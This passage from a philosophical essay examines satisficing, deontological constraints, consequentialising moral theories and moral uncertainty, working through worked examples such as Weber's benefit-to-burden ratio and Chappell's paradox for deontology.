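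This answers the charge of incoherence, because Suzy isn't breaking any rule she accepts. But the view may still be false. If both offers for the house are above the point at which the seller is no longer required to seek more money, she is allowed to take $150,000 when she could have $160,000, and few people will accept that. The defender can set the point higher, but the same problem arises with a higher pair of offers.

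The view is also in tension with the fitting-attitude analysis, which implies that if 80 is better than 60, Suzy ought to prefer 80. So at most she may *choose* 60, even though she ought to prefer 80.

### Projects without a maximum

Tenenbaum defends satisficing differently, by considering long projects with no exact measure of success. Mary wants to run a marathon and also wants to sing. At any moment she would rather sing than train, and one more second of singing won't affect whether she is fit in time for the race. But if she reasons like this every second, she will never train, and she would much rather run the marathon than do all that extra singing. Tenenbaum thinks she would then have acted irrationally over the whole period without making a mistake at any particular moment. She is in much the same position as the man with Quinn's electrical device.

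Mary therefore has to go running at some moments when she would rather sing. She can't aim for the greatest amount of singing that still leaves her ready for the race, because no such amount exists. However long she sings, another second would do no harm, or at least none she could detect. So Tenenbaum concludes that she should aim for enough training and enough singing. A perfectly rational runner with the same two aims would have to do the same, so the conclusion doesn't depend on Mary's limited ability to calculate.

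David Schmidtz describes himself as a critic of satisficing, but he sees a role for it in how people run their lives. A person has several large aims that compete for her time, and she may have no common scale for comparing them. Settling for good enough in one part of her life leaves room for the others.

Both accounts are plausible, but neither helps the mayor. Mary aims for enough because nothing counts as the most, while the mayor has two finished plans and knows which is better. Tenenbaum accepts that some means to a single aim are often better than others. For example, someone building a house should prefer bricks to papier-mâché, other things being equal.

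### Adams on the best possible world

People get tired and run out of time, so it is hard to rule out that a lesser choice saved them effort or time. A perfect and all-powerful being would not have these limits. Leibniz held that God must create the best of all possible worlds. Some atheists accept this idea but argue that this world is plainly not the best possible, and so there is no God.

Robert Adams replied in a 1972 paper called *Must God Create the Best?* He assumed for the sake of argument that there is a best world, and claimed that God could still create a lesser one without doing anything wrong. He described a lesser world that meets three conditions:

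- None of its creatures would exist in the best world.
- None of them has a life so miserable that it would be better never to have existed.
- Each of them is at least as happy as it would be in any other world where it could exist.

If God created this world instead of the best one, he would wrong no one. Its creatures have no complaint, because they wouldn't exist in the best world. The happier creatures he could have made instead have no complaint either, because they don't exist. The choice also doesn't have to reveal a fault in God's character, since he might make it out of grace, which Adams understood as love that doesn't depend on how much its object deserves it.

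Some philosophers, including Slote, have taken this to mean that God can satisfice. Tucker disagrees, citing a passage in which Adams suggests that "the desire to create and love all of" a certain group might give God adequate grounds for making some creatures less happy than they could have been. On Tucker's reading, God would still aim to make each creature as happy as possible, but his love for the others would give him a reason to choose less happiness for it.

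A critic can reply that a perfect being should make the perfect choice, not just a permissible one. We often think people can do more than morality requires. But Tucker points out that they usually do so by sacrificing something of their own, and God wouldn't be keeping anything for himself by creating the lesser world.

Pettit's challenge applies here too. God could presumably love the creatures of the best world just as much, so love doesn't explain why he would choose the less happy ones instead. Adams can reply that grace is not a response to merit, so it doesn't have to favour the better candidates. That may be a good defence of God's freedom to create the lesser world, but it doesn't make that world better, and an impartial onlooker would still have reason to hope for the best one.

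### Two kinds of threshold

In ethics, satisficing has a clearer purpose. If people must always bring about the best available outcome, most of them will have to give away much of what they own, which seems too much to ask. *Satisficing consequentialism* is meant to avoid this problem. On this view, an act is permissible if its outcome is either the best available or good enough.

Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes two ways to understand "good enough". An absolute threshold is a fixed level of goodness, such as 50. A comparative threshold is a reasonable share of the largest improvement the agent could make, such as 80%.

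| Value if she does nothing | Best she can achieve | Absolute threshold requires | Comparative threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 68 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 92 |

Hurka rejects the comparative version for goods such as pleasure and happiness because it would let you relieve only part of someone's agony even when you could relieve all of it at no cost. He finds the absolute version attractive for these goods. It requires us to help people who are miserable, but not to fetch chocolate for a man who is already content.

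To Hurka, the absolute version seems wrong for goods such as knowledge and achievement. Bach or Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort, and it is hard to believe that someone so gifted has no duty to develop his talents further. Hurka thinks the way people ordinarily speak reflects this difference between happiness and achievement. The advice in a popular song is to be happy, not to be as happy as possible, but the Olympic motto is "Faster, higher, stronger". If he is right, a society of contented people who achieve little might be good enough by the standard of happiness but a serious failure by the standard of achievement.

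### Preventing something better

These thresholds apply only to outcomes, and an agent can reach a good enough outcome by making things worse. *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) argues that every version of the theory permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one.

Suppose a clinic's vaccine will save 100 people if nobody interferes. A visitor unplugs the freezer for an hour, some of the vaccine spoils, and only 92 people survive. If an act is permissible whenever its outcome is good enough, and saving 90 people is good enough, then her act was permissible, even though she let eight people die whom she could have saved by doing nothing. A threshold of 90% of the best available outcome gives the same result, and raising the threshold to 99 would still allow her to spoil one person's dose. Strangely, a visitor who leaves the freezer alone seems, on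 this view, to have done more than duty requires, since saving 90 would have been enough.

Tim Mulgan gives an example that involves no interference. A man can leave a locked room only by typing a number into a computer, which will lift that many people out of poverty without any sacrifice on his part. He knows how many poor people there are. It would be monstrous to type a smaller number because it was good enough, when a larger one is just as easy.

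### A limit on effort

In these cases, doing less saves the agent no effort. Satisficing was meant to help people when doing the best would be too demanding, so Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* applies the threshold to effort instead of outcomes. On this view, morality can demand effort up to some limit *X*. An act is permissible if the agent has no alternative with a better outcome that takes at most *X* effort, or at most as much effort as the act itself if the act takes more than *X*.

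The visitor's act fails this test, because leaving the freezer alone takes no effort. So does typing the smaller number.

Chappell uses "effort" to mean willpower. Suppose one man would have to decide to give a large part of his savings to charity, while another has arranged the same gift in his sleep and only has to refrain from cancelling it. The cost is the same, but Chappell thinks the first man faces a heavier demand. The limit also varies from person to person, because *X* is the effort it takes someone to show adequate concern for others. A selfish man has to try harder than a kind one, so he can't use his selfishness as an excuse.

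Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his view concerns hobbies. Someone who practises the violin could usually do more good by putting the same willpower into something else, so his view seems to forbid practising. He replies that giving up every such project for life would take enormous willpower. He accepts that anyone who could do so easily should.

*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2024) raises another problem, which *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber, 2025) illustrates with an example. A runaway trolley is about to kill a group of people, and a bystander has his leg caught in a bear trap. He can tear himself free, losing the leg, and hobble to one of two bridges. He could stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man onto the track from the nearer bridge, or by using a sandbag from the other, which is slightly further away.

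Suppose the limit *X* is 100, and reaching the nearer bridge takes an effort of 150 and the further one 152. The bystander may stay where he is, because both bridges are above the limit. He may also use the sandbag. But because the sandbag would take more effort, he may kill the man instead. It seems outrageous that he would be allowed to kill someone to save himself a few steps.

Chappell says the limit should depend on the circumstances, so that nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do far more. But raising *X* to 152 would require the bystander to sacrifice his leg, which the limit was meant to prevent. No single value of *X* allows him to stay put and also forbids him to kill the man.

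Weber also describes a dilemma from another paper by Slater. A woman gives all her savings to charity, which is far more than morality requires. She chooses the second-best charity because it studies a disease that her mother hoped to cure. If both gifts count as equally hard for her, she is wrong under Chappell's rule not to choose the best one, which seems harsh. If her slight preference makes giving to the best charity harder, the rule permits her choice. But by the same reasoning, someone who has entered a burning building could rescue two people and leave a third behind because he slightly dislikes that person.

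### The ratio of benefit to burden

Weber concludes that the mistake is to set a fixed limit on burdens at all. He proposes to compare the extra good that a more burdensome act would do with the extra burden:

ratio = (good done by the harder act − good done by the easier act) ÷ (burden of the harder act − burden of the easier act)

An act is permissible if it passes two tests. First, no alternative is better without being more burdensome. Second, for any alternative that is both better and more burdensome, the ratio of added good to added burden does not exceed some threshold.

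In the trolley case, the rule gives a combination of verdicts that no fixed limit could. If each life counts for 100 and the threshold is 5, using the sandbag instead of staying put does 500 more good for a burden of 152. That ratio is about 3.3, below the threshold, so the bystander may stay put. Using the sandbag instead of killing the man does 100 more good for an extra burden of 2. That ratio is 50, above the threshold, so the bystander may not kill him.

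Weber's rule also gives different verdicts from Chappell's in both easy and hard cases. Suppose a man has a spare bouquet that his elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but it is raining and his chair is comfortable. Chappell's rule requires him to take it to her, because that is easy. Weber thinks nobody would blame him for staying in. In a hard case, a man trapped on a railway track can save himself only by blowing up a crowded train. Holding back would take immense willpower, perhaps more than any fixed limit allows, but Weber thinks the man must do so because so many lives are at stake. Scheffler proposed a rule with the same structure in 1982, but he based it on the claim that people may give their own interests extra weight, which Weber's version doesn't rely on.

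The rescuer in the burning building must now save the third person, because a slight dislike is a tiny burden compared with a life. But by the same reasoning, the woman who gave to the second-best charity may be to blame. If the best charity would have saved one more life and her preference is slight, the ratio of benefit to burden is very high, yet Slater thinks it would be inappropriate to blame her.

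The formula by itself doesn't rule out spite either. Suppose a man longs to burst a child's soap bubble. Holding back would take an effort of 3 and spare the child a disappointment of 2. The ratio is well below 5, so the formula permits him to burst it. This is a small-scale version of Bradley's objection. Chappell avoids the problem by raising the limit for anyone who needs willpower to overcome malice. A defender of the ratio could adapt his answer by not counting frustrated malice as a burden.

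### Permission and preference

All these rules set out what people *may* do. Tenenbaum observes that nobody claims a person ought to pass up an option she knows is best because a lesser one is good enough. Chappell goes further, holding that people have most reason to do whatever has the best outcome. He uses the limit on effort to decide when they deserve blame for doing less. Weber says utilitarians can accept his rule and still believe this about reasons. A donor who has done enough by either rule can consistently wish she had given more.

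The objector can therefore accept that people are free to satisfice and still deny that it makes sense to *want* the lesser outcome. The difference appears when someone else changes the outcome after the choice. Suppose a friend who doesn't know that the man declined the chocolate hands him a bar. If he merely thought he was fine without it, he has no reason not to enjoy it. If he gives it back, he must have something against eating it, such as a resolution to be moderate, and this explains his preference better than his contentment does.

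The same is true of the mayor. If she chose library C only because it was good enough, she should be pleased to learn that the builder has misread the order and is building B at the same price. If she is sorry, she must think there is a reason for C or against B, perhaps an obligation to somebody.

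## Moral reasons to prefer a less good outcome

Suppose the council did promise the donor that it would keep the archive. Library B is still better than library C, even counting the donor's disappointment, but the mayor builds C because of the promise. She now has a reason against building B, which she lacked when she merely thought C was good enough. It is less clear that she has a reason to *want* C. If the donor released the council from its promise, she would probably be delighted and build B.

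Non-consequentialists believe that several kinds of moral reason can count against bringing about the best outcome. Some may work like the promise, which rules out one way of reaching the better outcome but leaves everyone free to hope for it. Others may make the less good outcome the one a decent person would hope for.

### Constraints, prerogatives and procedures

Kamm (2024) discusses a case in which a doctor could kill one healthy person and use his organs to save five patients who will otherwise die. Kamm assumes that saving the five would be the greater good, but killing him still seems impermissible.

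In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick called limits of this kind *side constraints*. He contrasted them with the goal of minimising rights violations, which would sometimes require violating one person's rights to protect those of several others. A side constraint rules out certain ways of pursuing any goal, including that one. Nozick's reason was that each person has only one life, and no larger social being gains when someone loses theirs for the sake of others. *Civic Trust* (Preston-Roedder, 2017) gives everyday examples. We may not steal a wallet to donate the cash to famine relief, or break a promise to help a colleague move because we have met someone whose need is slightly more urgent.

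*Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley 2013) explains why constraints can look paradoxical. Suppose Ann can stop Bill and Carl from each killing an innocent person, but only by killing an innocent person herself. If such killings are so terrible, it seems strange that morality would forbid the choice that leads to fewer of them. Deontologists, who believe in constraints, often answer that each of us has a separate aim. In the version given by *Deontological ethics*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann's aim is that *she* does not kill, and Bill's is that he does not. Kamm appeals instead to the status of persons. If Ann were permitted to kill one person to save two, then everyone, including the two, would be someone whom others may kill for the greater good.

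Scheffler defended a different exception, the *agent-centred prerogative*, which lets people give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Suppose a surgeon stays near her friends and elderly father, although moving to a country with few surgeons would do 100 units of good for others and leave her 20 units worse off. If she may give her own loss six times its usual weight, it counts as 120 units, so she may stay. She may also choose to move, and she must move if it would do 500 units of good for others.

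Chappell points out in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that if a theory always requires the best outcome, nobody can do more than duty requires. He also reports that many people are suspicious of complaints that morality demands too much, because the well-off have an obvious interest in making them and poor people bear much greater burdens when the well-off give little. Defenders of prerogatives reply that only the well-off are being asked to *do* something, so only they can ask whether the request is reasonable.

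Shelly Kagan found a problem with Scheffler's proposal. If the surgeon may refuse to spend $10,000 to save a stranger, then by the same reasoning it seems she may kill a stranger to inherit $10,000. To avoid this, a defender of prerogatives has to add a constraint against killing, but Scheffler doubted that anyone could justify constraints.

Fairness can also be a reason not to choose the best outcome. A hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it. Dora would live another 30 years with the drug and Eli another 29. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, although this lowers the expected benefit from 30 years to 29.5.

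Consent matters too. A patient who fully understands her situation refuses an amputation that would save her life. Her doctors correctly believe that she would be glad of it within a year, but it would still be wrong for them to sedate her and operate.

What people may reasonably hope for differs between these cases. The surgeon and her father may want her to stay, but a stranger with no stake would presumably hope she goes. A nurse can insist on the coin toss and hope that Dora wins it. The patient's brother can hope she changes her mind, but it would be odd to believe in her right to refuse the operation and also hope that a doctor ignores it and operates in the night.

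### Whether to hope that others respect the constraint

In *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018), Kieran Setiya argues that this last reaction applies to constraints in general. He starts from the common view that one may not kill one person to prevent five killings. He adds that when you should not harm one person in a way that will benefit others, you generally should not want anybody else to do so either. A bystander should therefore prefer the outcome in which five people die ("Five Killings") to the one in which somebody kills a sixth person to save them ("One Killing to Prevent Five"). *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) quotes an earlier draft of Setiya's paper.

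This answers one objection to constraints, which is that they require people to protect their own innocence at the expense of others. If everyone ought to hope that Ann refuses to kill, her refusal is not selfish.

To explain how anyone can prefer five killings to one, Setiya follows the story as it unfolds. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them only by pressing a button that drops a stranger from a bridge into its path. Setiya claims that when people will die unless someone saves them *in this way*, the situation is already as bad as if they were certain to die: "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done." On this view, pressing the button adds another death without making the situation any better.

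Setiya interprets "better" in terms of what one should prefer, so he regards Five Killings as the better outcome. His definition of consequentialism, quoted in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), combines two claims: you should do whatever has the consequences you should prefer, and which consequences you should prefer doesn't depend on who you are. He concludes that a consequentialist in this sense can refuse to press the button, because five deaths are preferable to the one killing that would prevent them.

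If Setiya is right, bystanders should want the outcome with more deaths, but they do not rank that outcome as worse. The objector can accept this, because Five Killings is the less good outcome only for someone who measures goodness by the number of survivors.

Chappell, who wrote both posts, finds Setiya's conclusion hard to believe. He argues that if killing one person to prevent five killings is worse than five ordinary killings, then killing one person to prevent five killings of *that* kind must be worse than 25 ordinary killings, and each further step multiplies the number by five again. A reader replied that the badness need not multiply. On Setiya's account, the new killing adds one injury to a list that already contains the other five, so One Killing to Prevent Five is about as bad as six killings, however the series continues. Chappell thought this a plausible reading, but asked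 where the badness could be if the five faced an accident instead of a murderer, since the accident never happens once someone has saved them.

### Chappell's new paradox

Chappell later developed a stronger argument, which he summarises in *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*. He compares four outcomes in which five murderers have each set out to kill somebody, and an agent may be able to stop them all by killing a sixth person.

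The argument can be illustrated with a scale of how strongly a decent bystander should prefer one outcome to another. Five Killings is at 0, and a difference of 1 is the strength of her preference that one ordinary murder not take place.

| Outcome | What the agent does | People killed | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person, which saves the five | 1 | Below 0, if bystanders should oppose the killing |
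| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway | 6 | −1 or higher |
| Six Killings | Murders one person for no good reason | 6 | −1 |

Six Killings is at −1 because it contains one more ordinary murder than Five Killings. Failed Prevention can't be lower, since trying to save five people is not a worse motive than having no reason.

The argument then runs as follows.

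1. The agent would act wrongly by killing one person to prevent five killings, and ought to let Five Killings happen.
2. If it would be wrong to bring about one outcome and permissible to bring about the other, a bystander should prefer the permissible one.
3. So she should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, which puts the latter below 0.
4. Failed Prevention is at −1 or higher, so the gap between successful and failed prevention is less than 1.
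5. But once the agent has killed the sixth person, five more lives depend on whether the attempt succeeds. A bystander should care about this much more than about one ordinary murder, so the gap should be much greater than 1.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Intuitively the gap should be around 5, but less than 1 is available. Chappell shows that the contradiction remains even if step 2 is weakened so that bystanders are merely *permitted* to prefer that the agent refrain. He makes an exception for people with strong interests of their own at stake, such as the parent of one of the five.

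One response is to reject step 5. Chappell argues that Setiya is unknowingly committed to doing so, because if the damage was done when the five came under threat, their survival repairs little of it. Chappell thinks this is unacceptable, since the sixth person is dead in both outcomes and the only remaining difference is whether five others die too. A deontologist who treats that difference as minor does not take killing seriously, which was supposed to be the point of the constraint.

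Another response is to reject step 2. On the view Chappell calls *quiet deontology*, a constraint applies only to the agent. Ann must not kill, but everyone else may hope that she does. This avoids the contradiction, because One Killing to Prevent Five can then be well above 0. But it also makes morality look strange, because if people have a dignity that the agent must respect, it is hard to see why a bystander may be glad when the agent ignores it. A quiet deontologist should also hope that other people become consequentialists, since she would prefer the results. Chappell compares her to an egoist who urges everybody to be selfish.

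One reader defended the quiet deontologist's public advocacy of constraints, arguing that violating rights rarely leads to better outcomes in practice, so people who accept constraints may do more good than people who calculate outcomes. Chappell largely agreed, but noted that the deontologist would then be promoting constraints for the same reason many consequentialists already do. He accepts constraints for that reason too.

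According to Chappell's *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, nearly every deontologist who has commented on the paper chose the quiet view, and one journal rejected it as uninteresting because the quiet view seemed so obvious. Chappell thinks principled deontologists should look for a way to save the other view, which he calls *robust*.

A deontologist might reconcile the two attitudes by denying that a single scale covers both. While Ann is still deciding, a bystander can oppose the killing. Once Ann has killed, it is too late to oppose it, and the bystander can hope as strongly as anyone that the five survive. Each attitude makes sense at the time the bystander has it. They conflict only if both come from one fixed ranking of complete outcomes, which Chappell assumes by asking what an ideal observer would prefer. Sen's guest, who liked the best chair only if the host chose it, also had preferences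 that depended on the choice someone faced. But a deontologist who gives this reply can no longer treat opposition to the killing as a judgement that Five Killings is the better outcome. She objects to what Ann would do, and she may find five deaths as terrible as the utilitarian does.

Constraints therefore give little support for wanting a less good outcome as such. Quiet deontologists want the better outcome but forbid one way of reaching it. Setiya wants the outcome with fewer survivors, but thinks that outcome is better. A bystander who wanted a less good outcome as such would have to prefer Five Killings, agree that it is worse, and explain why "better" doesn't mean "what one ought to prefer".

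### Whether there is a best state of affairs

Foot suggested that "the best state of affairs" may have no meaning as consequentialists use it, which would undercut the comparison between better and worse outcomes. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985), she accepted that a benevolent person can call it a better state of affairs when a rescue boat reaches five people instead of one. But in her view the phrase gets its meaning from what benevolence aims at, and benevolence may aim only at what justice allows. Justice forbids the doctor to kill his healthy patient, and Foot denied that we can then step outside the virtues and say that the patient's death would still have been best overall.

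Judith Jarvis Thomson reached a similar conclusion from the way the word "good" works. In *Normativity* (2008), she argued that whatever is good is good in some particular way. A woman can be good at chess, and rain can be good for the roses. We know what a good toaster would be like because toasters have a job to do. Pebbles have no such job, so someone who asks for a good pebble has to explain whether she means good for skimming or for holding down papers. Thomson thought that calling a state of affairs good required the same kind of explanation.

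If Foot and Thomson are right, nothing can be optimised by the true standard, because no such standard ranks whole outcomes. In premise 1 of the original argument, that one outcome is more optimised than another only if it is better, the word "better" then refers to nothing. A resident who wants library C may be choosing the library that is worse for children, better for historians and required by the promise, but there is no further fact about which library is better overall. She is therefore not choosing the worse outcome, though she can't call C better overall either.

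This seems too strong in some cases. An earthquake that kills five thousand people is worse than one that kills five, and we can say so without asking "worse as what?" Foot and Thomson can explain such judgements, because a benevolent person wants fewer deaths and each death is bad for the person who dies. They doubt that we can move from these limited comparisons to a ranking that covers everything, including injustice.

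Scheffler replied to Foot in 1985 that the puzzle about constraints doesn't need a ranking of states of affairs, only a moral goal of having fewer killings. If someone accepts a goal and knows which of two options serves it better, it seems rational for her to choose that option, other things being equal, yet a constraint forbids that choice. Setiya and Chappell ask what a decent bystander should prefer, which also avoids mentioning good states of affairs. But the bystander may have no view about some pairs of outcomes, and Foot could say that in those cases "the better outcome" refers to nothing.

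Hurley blames the standard theory of action for making a ranking of outcomes seem so hard to avoid. On this theory, people act because they desire some state of affairs and believe that their action will bring it about. A reason to act then seems to be a reason to want an outcome. According to the *Review of Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), anyone persuaded by Hurley must either abandon the standard theory or become a consequentialist, and Hurley abandons the theory. A mayor who keeps a promise to a donor is doing what she said she would do, and she needn't desire a world that contains one more kept promise.

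### Turning a promise into a ranking

Other philosophers think that no moral theory requires rejecting the ranking, because the ranking can take into account whatever matters morally. To *consequentialise* a theory is to rebuild it as one on which people should always bring about the best outcome. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, proposes ranking outcomes by whatever the non-consequentialist thinks makes acts right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new theory must give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original in every possible world.

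Suppose library B is worth 80 and library C is worth 70, leaving aside the promise. The council holds that it must keep its promise unless doing so would sacrifice too much value. Subtracting 20 from an outcome's value for each broken promise it contains turns this view into a ranking. B now scores 60 and C still scores 70, so the council maximises by building C.

This ranking fails when one broken promise prevents others. Suppose the scandal over the archive would shame two neighbouring councils into keeping promises they would otherwise break. If our council keeps its promise, two promises are broken and the outcome scores 30. If it breaks its promise, only that one is broken and the outcome scores 60. The ranking therefore favours breaking the promise, which a constraint forbids. The usual repair is to count only the council's *own* broken promises.

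If the scandal would instead make our council keep two of its own promises next year, the repaired ranking again puts breaking this one above keeping it. Someone who thinks the council must still keep its word today has to count only the promises it breaks now.

| Effect of breaking the promise | Broken promises that count | Score for keeping it (C) | Score for breaking it (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
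| No effect on other promises | All | 70 | 60 |
| Two other councils keep theirs | All | 30 | 60 |
| Two other councils keep theirs | The council's own | 70 | 60 |
| The council keeps two more next year | The council's own | 30 | 60 |
| The council keeps two more next year | The council's own, today | 70 | 60 |

The consequentialiser can match an absolute duty by ranking every outcome in which the council breaks a promise today below every outcome in which it doesn't.

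By the last row, the ranking is specific to one council on one day. The neighbours didn't make this promise, so they rank the same outcomes differently, and by their ranking our council should break it. This method therefore yields something like an unstated deontology. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Portmore's later book, *Commonsense Consequentialism*, makes room for constraints by letting rankings vary with the evaluator.

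Setiya and Tom Dougherty keep a single ranking of outcomes for everyone by treating violations committed to prevent other violations as especially undesirable. In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore dismisses this option as deeply implausible. He notes that even Setiya suggests that, other things being equal, each of us should prefer someone else breaking a promise to breaking one ourselves. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (2022) offers another way to keep the ranking neutral. It assesses outcomes in the first person, so everyone can rank "I break my promise" equally low, although the words describe a different event for each person.

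Allowing for prerogatives requires another device, because a single ranking normally makes only the top option permissible. Portmore uses two rankings, one based on moral reasons and one on all of a person's reasons together. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. For the surgeon, moving abroad might score 100 on the moral ranking and staying 40. If staying scores at least as high as moving when all her reasons count, she may do either. Moving is still morally better, but she isn't required to do it.

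### Theories that no ranking can match

James Dreier, who helped to develop this recipe, holds that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. He calls this claim, quoted in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the Extensional Equivalence Thesis. The name comes from logic, where the extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. *Going Algorithmic* likewise treats a theory's extension as its set of verdicts, so two theories can share the same verdicts and give completely different reasons for them.

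Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that consequentialism would be empty if every theory had a consequentialist counterpart. To show that it isn't empty, he defines it precisely in terms of maximising the good and breaks the definition into three conditions: agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas, and dominance. He then describes theories that violate each condition.

The promise case shows why neutrality matters. Let X be an outcome in which our council keeps its promise and a neighbour breaks one, and let Y be the reverse. The constraint requires X if our council has to choose between them, but Y if the neighbour does. A neutral ranking would have to place X above Y and Y above X, so no neutral ranking matches the constraint.

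A theory that allows moral dilemmas is also hard to restate as a maximising theory, which permits any top-ranked option. Suppose a man has made two promises and can't keep both, and the original theory implies that he acts wrongly whichever he breaks. Any ranking of his two options puts at least one at the top, so the maximising version permits an act that the original theory forbids.

Other theories are hard to express as a fixed ranking of options because their verdict on two options can change when a third is added. Suppose a passer-by can stay outside a burning building or go in, at great risk, to save one child. Many people think both choices are permissible, so if only the best option is permitted, the two must rank equally. Now suppose that once inside she could save a second child at no further risk. She may still stay outside, but it would be wrong to go in and save only one. Saving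 one child now ranks below staying outside, so no fixed ranking of the two options fits both cases.

Dreier and Portmore can respond to each of these objections. They already let the ranking vary from person to person. They claim only that *plausible* theories have counterparts, and can deny that theories with dilemmas are plausible. They can also count the fact that the passer-by left a child she could easily have saved as part of her outcome, so that the options differ in the two situations. These are reasonable moves, but each gives up part of what "the best outcome" seemed to mean. Taken together, they may leave "best" meaning only "ranked first for this person, at this moment, given what else she could have done".

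*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* presents this point as a dilemma. If the ranking leaves out features that Kantians or Aristotelians consider relevant, its verdicts differ from theirs. If it includes all of them, the verdicts match, but the result is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

People who agree on the verdicts can also disagree about whether the killing is wrong because its outcome ranks lower, or the outcome ranks lower because the killing is wrong. In *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction*, Chappell imagines that lightning, not a person, knocks a bystander off the bridge, and his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Fewer people die and nobody has wronged anyone, so it would be bizarre to wish that the lightning had missed. Chappell infers that if we prefer Five Killings only when a person does the killing,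 we must already think the killing wrong. The wrongness would then explain the low ranking, which is the reverse of what consequentialists believe. A commenter who defended Setiya agreed that it matters whether a person does the killing, but denied that we must first judge it wrong. On the commenter's view, the same feature of the act that gives the agent a reason not to do it may also give everyone else a reason to hope he doesn't.

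### What the charge of wanting the worse outcome amounts to

In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) express consequentialism as a formula:

best act = the act, among those possible, whose consequences have the highest value

They say this isn't a tautology, though it may look like one, because many deontologists hold that certain acts are ruled out whatever the consequences. They model a constraint as removing acts from the set of possible acts without changing any values. The council can therefore keep B's score at 80, remove B from the list, and choose the best remaining option, C at 70. Or it can leave B on the list and lower its score to 60. It builds C either way, so its choice doesn't reveal which method it used, but it passes up a better outcome only under the first.

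This leaves the objector with a difficult choice. She may count any outcome as better if it comes first in some ranking that matches the person's verdicts. Then premise 1 holds, and nobody wants the less optimised outcome. But the resident who wants the archive kept, the admirer of unplanned towns and the person who would let five die rather than kill one all want what is most optimised by their own rankings, so the objection no longer rules out anything they want. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gave the same result, since it assigns utilities to any coherent preferences, whatever they are about.

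The objector may instead define "better" independently of what we should want, for example as "containing more total wellbeing". The claim that we should want the better outcome is then not true by definition. Someone who denies it because she thinks a kept promise or Cohen's old college matters apart from anybody's wellbeing may be mistaken, but she isn't contradicting herself.

The fitting-attitude analysis offers the objector a way between these. If the better outcome is the one that an impartial person ought to prefer, some preferences are mistaken, so the claim isn't empty, and it is hard to deny. But the claim doesn't settle which preferences are mistaken. Setiya and a utilitarian can both accept that we should want what we ought to prefer and still disagree about whether that is the outcome in which one person dies or the one in which five do. An objector who thinks a carefully engineered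 future would be better than a freer, less happy one needs a theory of what matters to show that an impartial person ought to prefer the engineered one.

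## What moral uncertainty adds

Few people can be certain of any theory of what matters. Someone may lean towards hedonism, the view that a life is good only to the extent that it is pleasant, and still suspect that friendship or freedom is good in itself. Philosophers call this kind of doubt, about which moral theory is true rather than about the facts, *moral uncertainty*. The argument that wanting less optimisation makes no sense depends on our knowing how outcomes rank, but we have to choose even when we don't know.

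Suppose Nadia is helping to plan a new town. One plan would give its residents as much pleasure as possible. Another would cultivate many goods, such as knowledge, art and friendship. A third is a mixture that leaves residents fairly free to change how they live.

Nadia's *credence* in a theory is how confident she is that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. She has a credence of 0.40 in hedonism, 0.35 in a view on which many things are good, and 0.25 in a view centred on autonomy, on which it matters most that people run their own lives. Each theory gives each town a score for *choiceworthiness*, or how strong the reasons to choose it are if the theory is true. The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option is the average of these scores, weighted by credence:

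expected choiceworthiness = sum, over all the theories, of (credence in the theory × the option's score on it)

| Town | Hedonism (0.40) | Many goods (0.35) | Autonomy (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for pleasure | 100 | 5 | 0 | 41.75 |
| Optimised for many goods | 5 | 100 | 40 | 47 |
| Mixed | 60 | 60 | 70 | 62.5 |

The mixed town wins easily, although Nadia is 75% confident that one of the other two is better and only the theory she finds least likely ranks it first.

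### Why doubts about morality might count

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness whenever they can compare choiceworthiness across moral theories. Their main reason is that this is how we treat uncertainty about facts. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that counts as a person but doesn't know whether chickens count. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person. If only factual doubts mattered, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

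Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, reject the comparison. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral theory, regardless of what she believes. It can still make sense to assign a probability to a moral theory, though this sounds odd because moral theories seem to be necessarily true or false. The thousandth digit of π is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out could sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

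Another of the book's examples is about Charlie, who is fairly sure that hedonism is true but takes seriously the view that achievement and friendship are good in themselves. He can plug into a machine that will make his life slightly more pleasant, but his friends and achievements will no longer be real. If hedonism is true, plugging in is better. Yet there seems to be a clear sense in which he shouldn't, because he would gain very little if he is right about hedonism and lose a great deal if he is wrong.

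### Knowing that something else is better

Charlie may believe he is choosing the better life, but Rebecca, in the same book, can't. She splits her credence equally between hedonism and the view that a good life consists in self-realisation. She could have a decadent life with enormous pleasure and almost no self-realisation, or a life of seclusion and study with enormous self-realisation and almost no pleasure. Or she could take a middle path with nearly all the pleasure of the first and nearly all the self-realisation of the second, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation.

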